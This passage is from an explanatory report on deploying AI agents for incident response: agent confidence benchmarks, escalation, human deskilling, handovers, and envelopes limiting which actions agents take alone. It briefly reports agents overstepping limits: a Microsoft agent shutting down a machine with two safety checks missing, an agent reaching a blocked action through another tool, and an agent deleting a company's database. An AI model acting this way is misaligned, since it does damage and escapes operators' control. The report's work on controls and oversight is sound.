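But it limits only the total number of misses, which can still occur in a row. Suppose the first 60 lists all contain the true cause. The working miss rate, α_t, climbs from 0.1 to 0.4, which shortens the lists. The company then migrates its database, and the next nine lists all miss before α_t drops below zero. Nine misses in 69 incidents is 13 per cent, which is within the limit, but the operator would have had nine wrong lists in a row just after the migration, when accurate lists were most needed.

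The method also needs to learn the true cause of each incident soon afterwards, but engineers may take days to establish it. If a restart clears the symptoms and the company records the wrong diagnosis as correct, the method treats a list that omitted the true cause as if it had included it, and shortens the next list. A list of "every possible cause" also covers an unknown cause only if it includes "none of these", which in practice means escalating the incident.

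Later work tries to make the method react faster. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, observe that earlier approaches can give too much weight to history. Their version adjusts γ over time, so an operator doesn't have to know in advance how quickly the system will change, and its guarantee applies to shorter periods. They tested it on stock market volatility and COVID-19 case counts. In both, outcomes arrive steadily and are soon known, whereas a company may have only a few serious incidents a month. The 2025 work on retrospective adjustment attributes slow adaptation partly to old predictions that stay fixed after the data have changed, so it revises them.

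### The confidence of 15 models

All of these methods work better if an agent is less confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two benchmarks for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The paper used the 26 τ-bench tasks that remained after earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

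The agents attempted each task five times. After finishing, they reviewed their own work and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Four of the study's measures matter here:

- Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, with answers grouped by confidence. A score of 0.93 means an average gap of seven percentage points.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.
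- Robustness to tool faults is accuracy when some tool calls fail, divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.
- Robustness to changed interfaces is the same ratio when field names, dates and other formats change.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, gives scores averaged over both benchmarks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives scores for GAIA alone. The table shows the lowest and highest of the 15 scores.

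| Measure | Both benchmarks | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.38 to 0.97 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but escalation depends most on discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the incidents it gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that is right in 80 per cent of incidents and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. Yet its confidence is useless for choosing which incidents to escalate, because any threshold escalates either all of them or none.

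On τ-bench, newer models are generally better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, they have not improved noticeably, and some of the most recent are worse. Princeton's pages on three models illustrate the change on τ-bench. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the oldest of the three, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers a model from December 2025, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers one from April 2026.

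| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Tool faults | Changed interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.41 is worse than guessing, because its confidence tended to be higher when it failed than when it succeeded. GPT-5.2 did little better than chance here, although its confidence was among the most useful on GAIA. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's confidence will be as informative on one kind of task as it was on another.

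Rabanser and colleagues also examined how accuracy changes when an agent abstains on the tasks where it is least confident. On GAIA, this improved accuracy modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models did no better than if they had abstained at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72, but that figure is based on few failures, because the model failed only about a fifth of its attempts at 26 tasks.

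#### What the robustness scores leave out

The robustness scores are less reassuring than they look because the disturbances were mild. The test harness introduced a fault in 20 per cent of tool calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent on successive retries. All three retries fail for 10.5 per cent of these faults, so only about 2 per cent of all calls ended in a lasting fault. On τ-bench, the harness also changed renamed parameters back to their original names before running a command. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what agents meet in practice and left out database migrations and new interface versions, which are routine in production systems.

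These scores also measure only accuracy, and an agent may stay accurate after a format change without detecting it. An agent that loses accuracy might still be safe if its confidence drops at the same time, but the ratio does not measure confidence.

The study also measures consistency between runs. For a task that an agent completes in a fraction p of its attempts, consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. On GAIA, the least accurate model (12.9 per cent correct) and the most accurate (79.2 per cent) both had a consistency of 0.84. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Smaller models also often matched or beat more capable ones on consistency.

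Neither benchmark includes production incidents or separates familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, when a refund had already gone through, but an operations agent needs a reliable confidence rating before it acts. Rabanser and colleagues defend self-assessment as the only method open to most users of leading models, because providers don't reveal the models' internal probabilities. A separate model could judge the agent's work instead, but this adds cost and delay.

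Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks markedly improved the agents' measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Wrong causes in a company's incident records can also make an agent look overconfident, or make it look well calibrated when it isn't.

### A detector applied to 1,000 incidents

Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar incidents are rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 incidents are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these but falsely flags 10 per cent of the rest.

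| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Left to the agent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector has cut the unfamiliar share of the incidents the agent handles itself from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Engineers may still think it is poor, because only 30 per cent of the incidents escalated to them are unfamiliar.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time escalations and wrong repairs take. Suppose, as before, that an escalation takes one hour and a wrong repair ten, and that the agent is right in 95 per cent of familiar incidents and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Escalating an unfamiliar incident then saves six hours on average, because it takes one hour but avoids a 70 per cent chance of losing ten. Escalating a familiar incident loses half an hour on average. The detector saves 240 hours on the 40 unfamiliar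 incidents it catches and loses 47.5 on the 95 false alarms, so it saves 192.5 hours overall. If only 5 incidents in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the same detector would catch 4 of them, raise about 100 false alarms, and lose about 26 hours overall.

Adding a second detector of the same quality helps only a little. If the company escalates whenever either detector raises an alarm, and their errors are independent, the two catch 48 of the 50 unfamiliar incidents. But they also flag about 180 familiar ones, so the net gain rises by only about five hours. If both detectors miss the same incidents, the second adds only false alarms. A second detector is more useful if a wrong repair can do far more than ten hours of damage.

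The detector's accuracy can also change. Suppose a migration raises the number of unfamiliar incidents from 50 to 200 in 1,000. If the detector still catches 80 per cent of them, it escalates 240 incidents in all and leaves 40 unfamiliar ones to the agent. But if the new causes produce familiar symptoms and the detector catches only half of the unfamiliar incidents, it escalates 180 in all and leaves 100 unfamiliar ones to the agent. An operator who tracks only the number of escalations would see a lower number in the more dangerous case.

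To estimate how many unfamiliar incidents a detector catches, a company can remove every record of one kind of incident, rebuild the detector, and check whether it flags that kind as new. Repeating this for other kinds gives an overall detection rate. This estimate will be imprecise. For example, detecting 40 kinds out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 67 to 89 per cent. The estimate may also be too high, because the test includes only kinds of incident that the company's engineers have already recognised and named.

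## Handing an unfamiliar incident to people

Escalating an unfamiliar incident helps only if the engineer who receives it can do better than the agent. That engineer may be out of practice, may have been asleep when the trouble started, and may find a system the agent has already changed.

### Less practice and harder cases

The classic account of this problem concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then faces several difficulties:

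- Skills fade without use. People develop a working knowledge of a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they seldom need it.
- Taking over requires more skill than routine work, because something has usually gone wrong.
- Building up a picture of the plant takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to act at once must do so with very little information.
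- Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. In software, automatic scaling might keep adding machines to a service with a memory leak, so that customers notice nothing until the company reaches its limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Engineers can quickly lose practice when an agent takes over repeat incidents. In the earlier example, a company has 80 repeat incidents and 20 new ones per quarter. If five engineers share the work and an agent takes over 72 of the repeats, each engineer's load falls from 20 incidents a quarter to fewer than six, and the share of those incidents that are new rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

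Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A software company could have engineers handle every tenth routine incident, though some repairs would be slower, and use a test system like SREGym as its simulator. Bainbridge argues persuasively but doesn't measure how fast diagnostic skill fades.

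### Measured effects on skill

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent afterwards. But the confidence interval includes a drop to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss.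 Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

In software, most experiments test how people learn rather than whether experts forget. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and did not finish the task significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this with an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which AI access raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations retained more than those who had the AI do the work, although participants chose how to use it. An engineer who questions the agent about its evidence may therefore stay in better practice than one who only approves its repairs.

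Engineers may also know less about the software they have to repair if an AI helped to write it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students who wrote programs with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those who used it. In a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

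Good results with an agent don't show that an engineer could manage alone. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with AI than they did after it was removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with 354 participants in which randomly assigned AI help with fractions reduced both persistence and later unaided performance. These experiments were short, used simple tasks, and didn't follow engineers on call.

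### Approving wrong advice

Many companies require a person to approve each repair, but people often accept wrong advice. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In another trial, wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI.

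If the agent misdiagnosed 70 per cent of unfamiliar incidents, as in the earlier example, and engineers caught wrong diagnoses as often as the very experienced readers did, the engineers would still accept a wrong diagnosis in about 38 per cent of unfamiliar incidents. The real figure could be higher or lower, because reading an image differs from investigating a live service.

People can also underuse good advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. He thinks the evidence of harm is too limited to show how large or lasting the effects are.

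In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of conference slides, Budichenko claims that human approval doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", and that senior engineers have lost skill. This is his opinion, and he offers no measurements of his own. As a precaution, engineers can write down their own first hypothesis before they read the agent's, though a fast-growing overload may not leave time for this.

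### When the agent should call

In August 2026, two engineers disagreed publicly about what happens before a person joins an incident. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to respond first. He argues that companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss small warning signs. An agent could investigate thousands of these signs, repair what it can, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

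Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this handoff to work in many incidents. He worries about complex incidents in which agents try a repair, make things worse, and only then call somebody. People would have to understand the original fault and the agents' behaviour together, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein supports this forecast with aviation accidents and the unexpected methods of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but not with a documented case of an operations agent making an incident worse before calling for help.

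| Question | Tane's assumption | Hochstein's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent recognise a problem it can't solve? | Yes, and it then calls a person | Perhaps only after its repairs have failed |
| When does a person join? | Once the agent has investigated and found no repair | After one or more harmful changes |
| Who approves repairs? | A person accepts or rejects code changes, though some repairs are automatic | Nobody, in the cases that worry him |

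Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the agent should be allowed to make changes without approval. If an engineer must approve every change, the agent can't worsen the incident by itself, but the engineer may still approve a harmful repair.

The evidence so far favours Hochstein on recognition. General-purpose agents' confidence often does little to distinguish their successes from their failures, and agents in SREGym tended to accept the first plausible cause. The evidence on recovery is less one-sided, because the SREGym agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. But those results don't show how much damage the failed attempts did, and the agents had no person to call for help.

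Products differ on when a person should join. Microsoft's *Incident platforms* describes an agent that can repeat an investigation up to a set limit before escalating. Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans* suggests autonomous operation for top-priority outages and human review for less severe alerts. Autonomous operation is reasonable for an urgent, familiar outage but risky for an unfamiliar one, where a wrong repair could do the most harm.

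If the rule for calling in people depends on the size of the problem, the agent doesn't have to recognise that the cause is new. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using the company's model as first responder for failures in the pipeline that builds and releases its software. The model decides whether to page an engineer by checking alerts against written criteria, such as an error rate above 2 per cent for more than five minutes. A rule like this would miss damage that does not raise the error rate.

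#### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Tane proposes a trial that any team can run. The team gives an agent read access and has it post its analysis of the noisiest alert before an engineer looks. For two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent did not. This is an easy way to find out whether the agent can deal with routine alerts, but it is a poor test of Hochstein's scenario. If 2 per cent of alerts are unfamiliar on average, a trial with 50 alerts has more than a one-in-three chance of including none. Read access alone also prevents the agent from making an incident worse, so the trial can't show whether it would. Engineers who have read the agent's answer may agree with it too easily, so they should record their own conclusions first.

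A better test would randomly assign serious incidents to have an engineer join either at the first alert or only when the agent asks. The company would record how many changes the agent made before the engineer joined, whether the service had got worse by then, and how long recovery took. Tane's case would be strong if agents usually asked for help before making a harmful change and recovery was no slower. Hochstein would have a good case if the late handovers included a few very long outages, even if the average recovery time was acceptable. Unfamiliar incidents are rare, so several companies would probably have to pool their results or stage incidents on a test system.

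### Many requests at once

Even an agent that asks for help at the right moment may have to wait. Staffing for the average number of requests works only if requests arrive more or less independently. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of needing help in a given hour. A team that can answer 20 requests an hour easily handles the average of ten. If a single event raises every agent's chance to 20 per cent, 200 requests arrive in an hour and 180 are left waiting. The team needs nine more hours to clear them, even if no others arrive.

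A broken network link can disrupt fifty services at once. If each service has its own agent, all fifty agents may correctly classify the incident as unfamiliar and page the same network engineer.

#### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to congestion.

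Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Signals began failing at about noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo notes that traffic and other causes account for some of the stops, so the total is not a count of unanswered requests.

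The delays affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most of the incidents reported to the city occurred between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, so stopping new trips did not end the trouble quickly. The agency cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the power cut.

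Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's own explanation supports this, since its rule for requesting help had become outdated as the fleet grew. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. By March 2026 the fleet had reached about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that month that 70 remote operators served it.

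Stanford CIS adds that some of the taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if remote workers treat each vehicle separately. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that vehicles there need to send fewer requests.

Both measures would suit operations agents. The harness could group requests that arrive together or involve the same dependency and page an engineer once, and the engineer could answer them all with a single instruction. A wrong instruction would also reach every agent, so the engineer might first order them to stop making changes and authorise a repair later. Pausing is not always safe, because an agent that waits during a retry storm leaves the service down, much as a taxi stopped in a junction blocks traffic.

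### What a handover should contain

An engineer joining an incident needs to know what has happened and what the agent is still doing. Bainbridge stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. The table uses invented details to show what an agent might pass on if it had blamed the database in the payment incident.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Impact | 18 per cent of payments have timed out since 14:02, and the share is rising |
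| Observations | Payment memory has climbed since the 13:40 release, with a link to the graph |
| Guesses | A slow database might be the cause, but this doesn't explain the memory growth |
| Not yet checked | Retry traffic from the checkout service |
| Actions and results | 14:09: restarted the database, and queries became slower. 14:12: raised its connection limit from 100 to 200, with no improvement |
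| How to undo them | Set the limit back to 100. The restart can't be undone, and the database's cache needs time to refill |
| Still in progress | No commands running, and the agent has had no write access since 14:15 |
| Owner | The on-call engineer accepted the incident at 14:18 |

If the agent keeps its observations apart from its guesses, the engineer can reach a different conclusion. If the message began with "database failure", the engineer might spend the first half hour on the database too. In conference slides, Papapanagiotou (2025) asks for a source for every claim an agent makes, which lets the engineer check the graph instead of trusting the summary. The harness should compile the list of the agent's actions from its own log rather than from the model's account.

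A summary also goes out of date quickly. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, another post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, argues that responders have to keep updating their shared picture of the impact, the hypotheses and who is pursuing each. Every entry in the summary therefore needs a timestamp. Somebody also has to take responsibility for the incident. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) recommends separating "received" from "owned", because an agent's automatic acknowledgement can stop further pages even though nobody has taken charge. These are practitioners' opinions, but they address an obvious risk and take little effort to follow.

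Finally, the engineer needs a way to stop the agent that does not rely on the model following an instruction. The harness can withdraw write access, cancel queued commands and block automatic retries, while leaving read access so the agent can still answer questions. It should show any half-finished command, because interrupting a database migration may be worse than letting it complete. The stop control and basic telemetry should not depend on the agent or the failing service. Bainbridge made a similar point about control rooms, where operators used to computer displays may lose those displays in the same emergency that requires them to take over.

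## Where agents can safely act alone

Cutting off a misbehaving agent only limits damage that has already begun. A company also has to decide beforehand which changes the agent may make without approval. That means comparing the damage a wrong change would do with the damage that continues while the agent waits for a person to approve the change.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Chow's rule for single diagnoses can also set a limit for a whole kind of action. Let e be the chance that the action is wrong, L the damage if it is, and D the cost of waiting for a person to decide. If the person always decides correctly, the agent should act alone when

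e × L < D

Suppose, hypothetically, that waiting costs $2,000. If a wrong restart loses $1,000 and the agent is wrong half the time, restarting costs $500 on average, which is less than waiting, so the agent may go ahead. For a deletion that would lose $1,000,000 if wrong, the agent may go ahead only if its error rate is below 0.2 per cent.

Taken literally, the formula would also allow a restart that never works, because even a certain loss of $1,000 is less than $2,000. But a failed restart leaves the incident open, and the company then has to wait for a person anyway. Adding that cost gives

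e × (L + D) < D, or equivalently e < D / (L + D)

The limit is now 67 per cent for the restart and still 0.2 per cent for the deletion. Allowing for human error raises the limits a little. If an engineer would wrongly carry out the deletion in 0.1 per cent of cases, the agent's limit for it rises to about 0.3 per cent.

The damage is often harder to estimate than the error rate. Pan and colleagues point out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose that one wrong restart in a hundred sets off a metastable failure costing $500,000. The average damage per wrong restart then rises from $1,000 to $5,990, and the acceptable error rate drops from 67 to 25 per cent. After 50 wrong restarts, a company would still have a 60 per cent chance of never having seen a metastable failure, so its records would probably make restarts look safer than they are.

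### Reversibility and reach

Reducing the damage from a wrong action can help more than making the agent more accurate. Suppose an agent changes a setting on 100 servers at once, a wrong change costs $100,000, and the acceptable error rate is 2 per cent. If the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a better model that halves its errors would still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is too often.

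Now suppose the agent changes two servers first. A health check detects 90 per cent of bad changes at that point and reverses them, so they do only $2,000 of damage. The other 10 per cent reach every server. The average damage from a wrong change is

0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $11,800

and the limit rises to 14.5 per cent. The original agent, still wrong one time in ten, may now act alone. But this depends heavily on the health check. If it detected only half of the bad changes, the limit would drop to 3.8 per cent and the agent would again have to ask.

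### How many trials an error rate needs

A low limit is also hard to verify. If an agent's true error rate is e, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below e, a company needs enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e

The approximation works for small error rates.

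| Action | Average damage if wrong | Acceptable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | $1,000 | 67% | 3 |
| Change a setting on two servers, then on the rest | $11,800 | 14.5% | 20 |
| Change the setting on all 100 servers at once | $100,000 | 2% | 152 |
| Delete a data volume | $1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |

A single error during the deletion trials would raise the number needed to about 2,400. The company with 100 incidents a quarter would need nearly four years to collect even 1,500, and its system would have changed long before then.

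The result also applies only to incidents like those in the sample. If 5 per cent of the 1,500 trials were unfamiliar incidents, the agent would have faced only 75. Even if it got all 75 right, its error rate on unfamiliar incidents could still be almost 4 per cent, about twenty times the limit. Repeats of one fault add even less evidence, because they are hardly independent trials. Withholding permission for irreversible actions is therefore usually more realistic than trying to prove that the agent is accurate enough.

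### The operating envelope

Developers of automated vehicles face a similar problem. They can't show that a car drives safely everywhere, so they specify an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", which may include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, only a system at the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't show that it is safe enough, they may have to narrow the domain.

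An operating envelope does the same for an operations agent. It states which actions the agent may take without approval and under what conditions. The example below covers one action in the payment service.

| Part of the envelope | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed action | Restart one payment server, after saving a copy of its memory |
| System state | At least 90 per cent of payment servers are healthy, and traffic is within last month's range |
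| Evidence | Memory has been above 90 per cent for ten minutes, and all telemetry is arriving |
| Rate limit | One server at a time and no more than three an hour |
| Test of success | Payments meet their target, and memory is still low an hour later |
| Conditions that suspend authority | A migration in the past two weeks, another incident in a connected service, or a failed first repair |
| Safe state | The agent makes no further changes and calls the on-call engineer |

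An ordinary program can check nearly all of these conditions without knowing the cause of the incident. Under the envelope, the agent therefore loses its authority to act alone in situations where unfamiliar incidents are more likely, whether or not it recognises the incident as unfamiliar.

The agent should stop acting alone during a migration, which can make its priors and its reading of the telemetry wrong. It should also stop when several faults occur at once, because they may interact in a way that none of its past cases shows, and after a failed repair, because the failure is evidence against its diagnosis. For example, suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of a cause, and the repair works in 95 per cent of incidents with that cause and 30 per cent of others. If the repair fails, the chance that the diagnosis was right drops to 39 per cent.

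The conditions for suspending an agent's authority can't be too sensitive, or the agent will never be allowed to act. A company that releases software every day can't suspend authority for two weeks after each release. It has to suspend authority only after the changes that matter most, such as a new database or retry policy, and accept that an apparently minor release will sometimes change what the telemetry means.

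An envelope can also fail even when all its conditions are met. For example, traffic within last month's range may still have crossed the threshold for a metastable failure. Engineers can add that threshold to the envelope if they have measured it. Otherwise, the rate limit at least restricts how much the agent can do before a person checks its work.

### Automatic, approved and forbidden actions

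The table sorts some typical actions, assuming a service with several interchangeable servers.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Automatic, with a limit on queries | It changes nothing, but heavy queries can slow a struggling database |
| Propose a code change for review | Automatic | It has no effect until somebody accepts it |
| Restart one server of many | Automatic within the envelope | Few users notice, but the restart erases memory that may hold evidence |
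| Add servers, up to a fixed number | Automatic within the envelope | The agent can remove them again, although they may hide a leak |
| Switch off a new feature that its owners have marked as optional | Automatic within the envelope | It takes seconds to reverse |
| Roll back a release | Approval | It may also remove later repairs |
| Move traffic away from a region | Approval | The remaining regions may not have room for it |
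| Change timeouts or retry policies | Approval | The harm may appear only under heavy load |
| Delete data or backups | Forbidden | Recovery may be impossible |
| Change its own permissions, limits or logs | Forbidden | It could then escape every other restriction |

Meta (2026) uses the second kind of action when a code change makes a service less efficient. Its coding agent looks up which functions slowed down and which change caused it, then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request (a proposed code change).

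An agent could automatically roll back a single isolated setting, but restoring the last version that worked is riskier. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google uses AI in operations, warns that this risk grows as AI speeds up programming. If dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, going back to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security repairs. The paper recommends switching off the faulty code or having an AI write a small correction instead.

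The agent must not propose a forbidden action, even for approval, so an engineer who wants to delete data has to do it without the agent. The rule is this strict because people accept many wrong suggestions. If an agent proposes a wrong deletion in 1 per cent of cases and engineers approve half of those, the average damage is still $5,000 per proposal, more than twice the cost of waiting.

The permission a command needs depends on the circumstances as well as the command itself. Google's paper gives the example of taking a group of machines out of service, which may be low-risk at a quiet time but high-risk at a regional peak. Microsoft similarly argues in an August 2026 article, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, that approval should depend on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

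Microsoft's own agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. It had permission and was following a familiar procedure, but two of the checks that made the procedure safe were missing. A rule requiring all five results to be present and recent would have stopped the agent, even if it didn't recognise that the situation was different.

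Microsoft is building a separate program to score each proposed action in this way, so that low-risk actions can proceed and others wait for review. Microsoft describes this program as the least settled part of its design.

### Controls outside the model

An instruction in the agent's prompt can't guarantee that it will stay within its envelope. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. A change might then go through these steps:

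1. The agent requests an action from a fixed list, such as restarting one payment server. It can't type arbitrary commands.
2. A separate program checks the request against the envelope and makes sure that nobody else is changing the same service.
3. The program performs a dry run, which predicts what the command would change without changing it.
4. It issues a credential for this action alone.
5. It applies the change to a small part of the system.
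6. A health check that the agent can't alter measures whether users are better or worse off.
7. The program extends the change, or reverses it and calls an engineer.

Google's version of the separate program, Actus, also checks that the action relates to an open incident, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. If Actus finds an elevated risk or an abnormal system state, it can require approval for an action that would otherwise be automatic. Engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' actions, blocks new ones, or withdraws their permission to act alone throughout the company.

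Microsoft's design limits each credential to one call, one destination and one operation, and never exposes it to the agent. A stray token with these limits would have been useless to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

The controls can still have gaps. Microsoft found that its agent could sometimes perform a blocked action by using a different tool. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* also warns that a custom rule can override even a ban that applies to every tool, though only administrators can create such rules. The system logs each override. Testers therefore need to check whether the agent can cause a forbidden effect by any route, not just whether one command fails.

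A dry run can show that one server will restart, but not how thousands of waiting customers will respond when it comes back. Staged changes help, but only if the health check runs long enough. Google's agent waits for a set period after a repair and finishes if the alert has cleared. In the payment incident, restarting helped only temporarily, so an agent that waited too briefly would treat the problem as fixed.

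Automatic reversal is also safe only under certain conditions. Zhao and colleagues explain that STRATUS is guaranteed not to leave a system worse off only if nobody else is making changes, each undo faithfully restores the previous state, and the risk of each step is bounded. The first condition is especially hard to meet in a serious incident, when several engineers and automatic scaling may be changing the system. A lock on the affected service helps, but the agent has to release it as soon as a person takes over.

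### Grades of evidence

Before giving an agent write authority, an operator needs enough evidence of the right kind. Zhao and colleagues use five grades of evidence.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design | The idea is feasible |
| E1 | Tested on a benchmark, often with deliberate faults | How the agent compares with others on that benchmark |
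| E2 | Replayed past production incidents | How it performs on realistic data, though with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployed it, or studied people using it | People use it, but not necessarily that incidents go better |
| E4 | Compared outcomes in production under controlled conditions | Whether services recover better and how much harm the agent does |

The only E4 result in their survey comes from Narya, which predates language-model agents. Narya predicts virtual machine failures and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. Its developers ran nine production experiments and reported fifteen months of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues think the evidence is strong because Narya has few possible actions and its results are easy to measure. The result is encouraging for actions such as restarts or migrations between machines, but it provides little evidence for an agent that can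 choose any command.

#### From replay to controlled rollout

A company can collect its own evidence in stages, giving the agent more authority only when the results justify it:

1. In replay, the agent investigates past incidents using only the telemetry available at each moment. The company compares its proposed actions with simple rules and with what engineers did.
2. On a test system, the agent makes real changes, and the company measures recovery, failed repairs and side effects.
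3. In shadow running, the agent investigates live incidents without write access and records what it would have done.
4. Under supervision, engineers approve each change, preferably after writing down their own diagnosis.
5. In a controlled rollout, the agent acts alone on a small, randomly chosen share of the incidents that fit the envelope. Engineers handle the rest, and the company compares recovery times and damage.

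Results from one stage are not a substitute for running the next. In shadow running, for instance, the agent proposes repairs but does not carry them out, so the best available measure is whether its proposals match what the engineers did. If the engineers restarted a server and the agent proposed a rollback, either might have been better.

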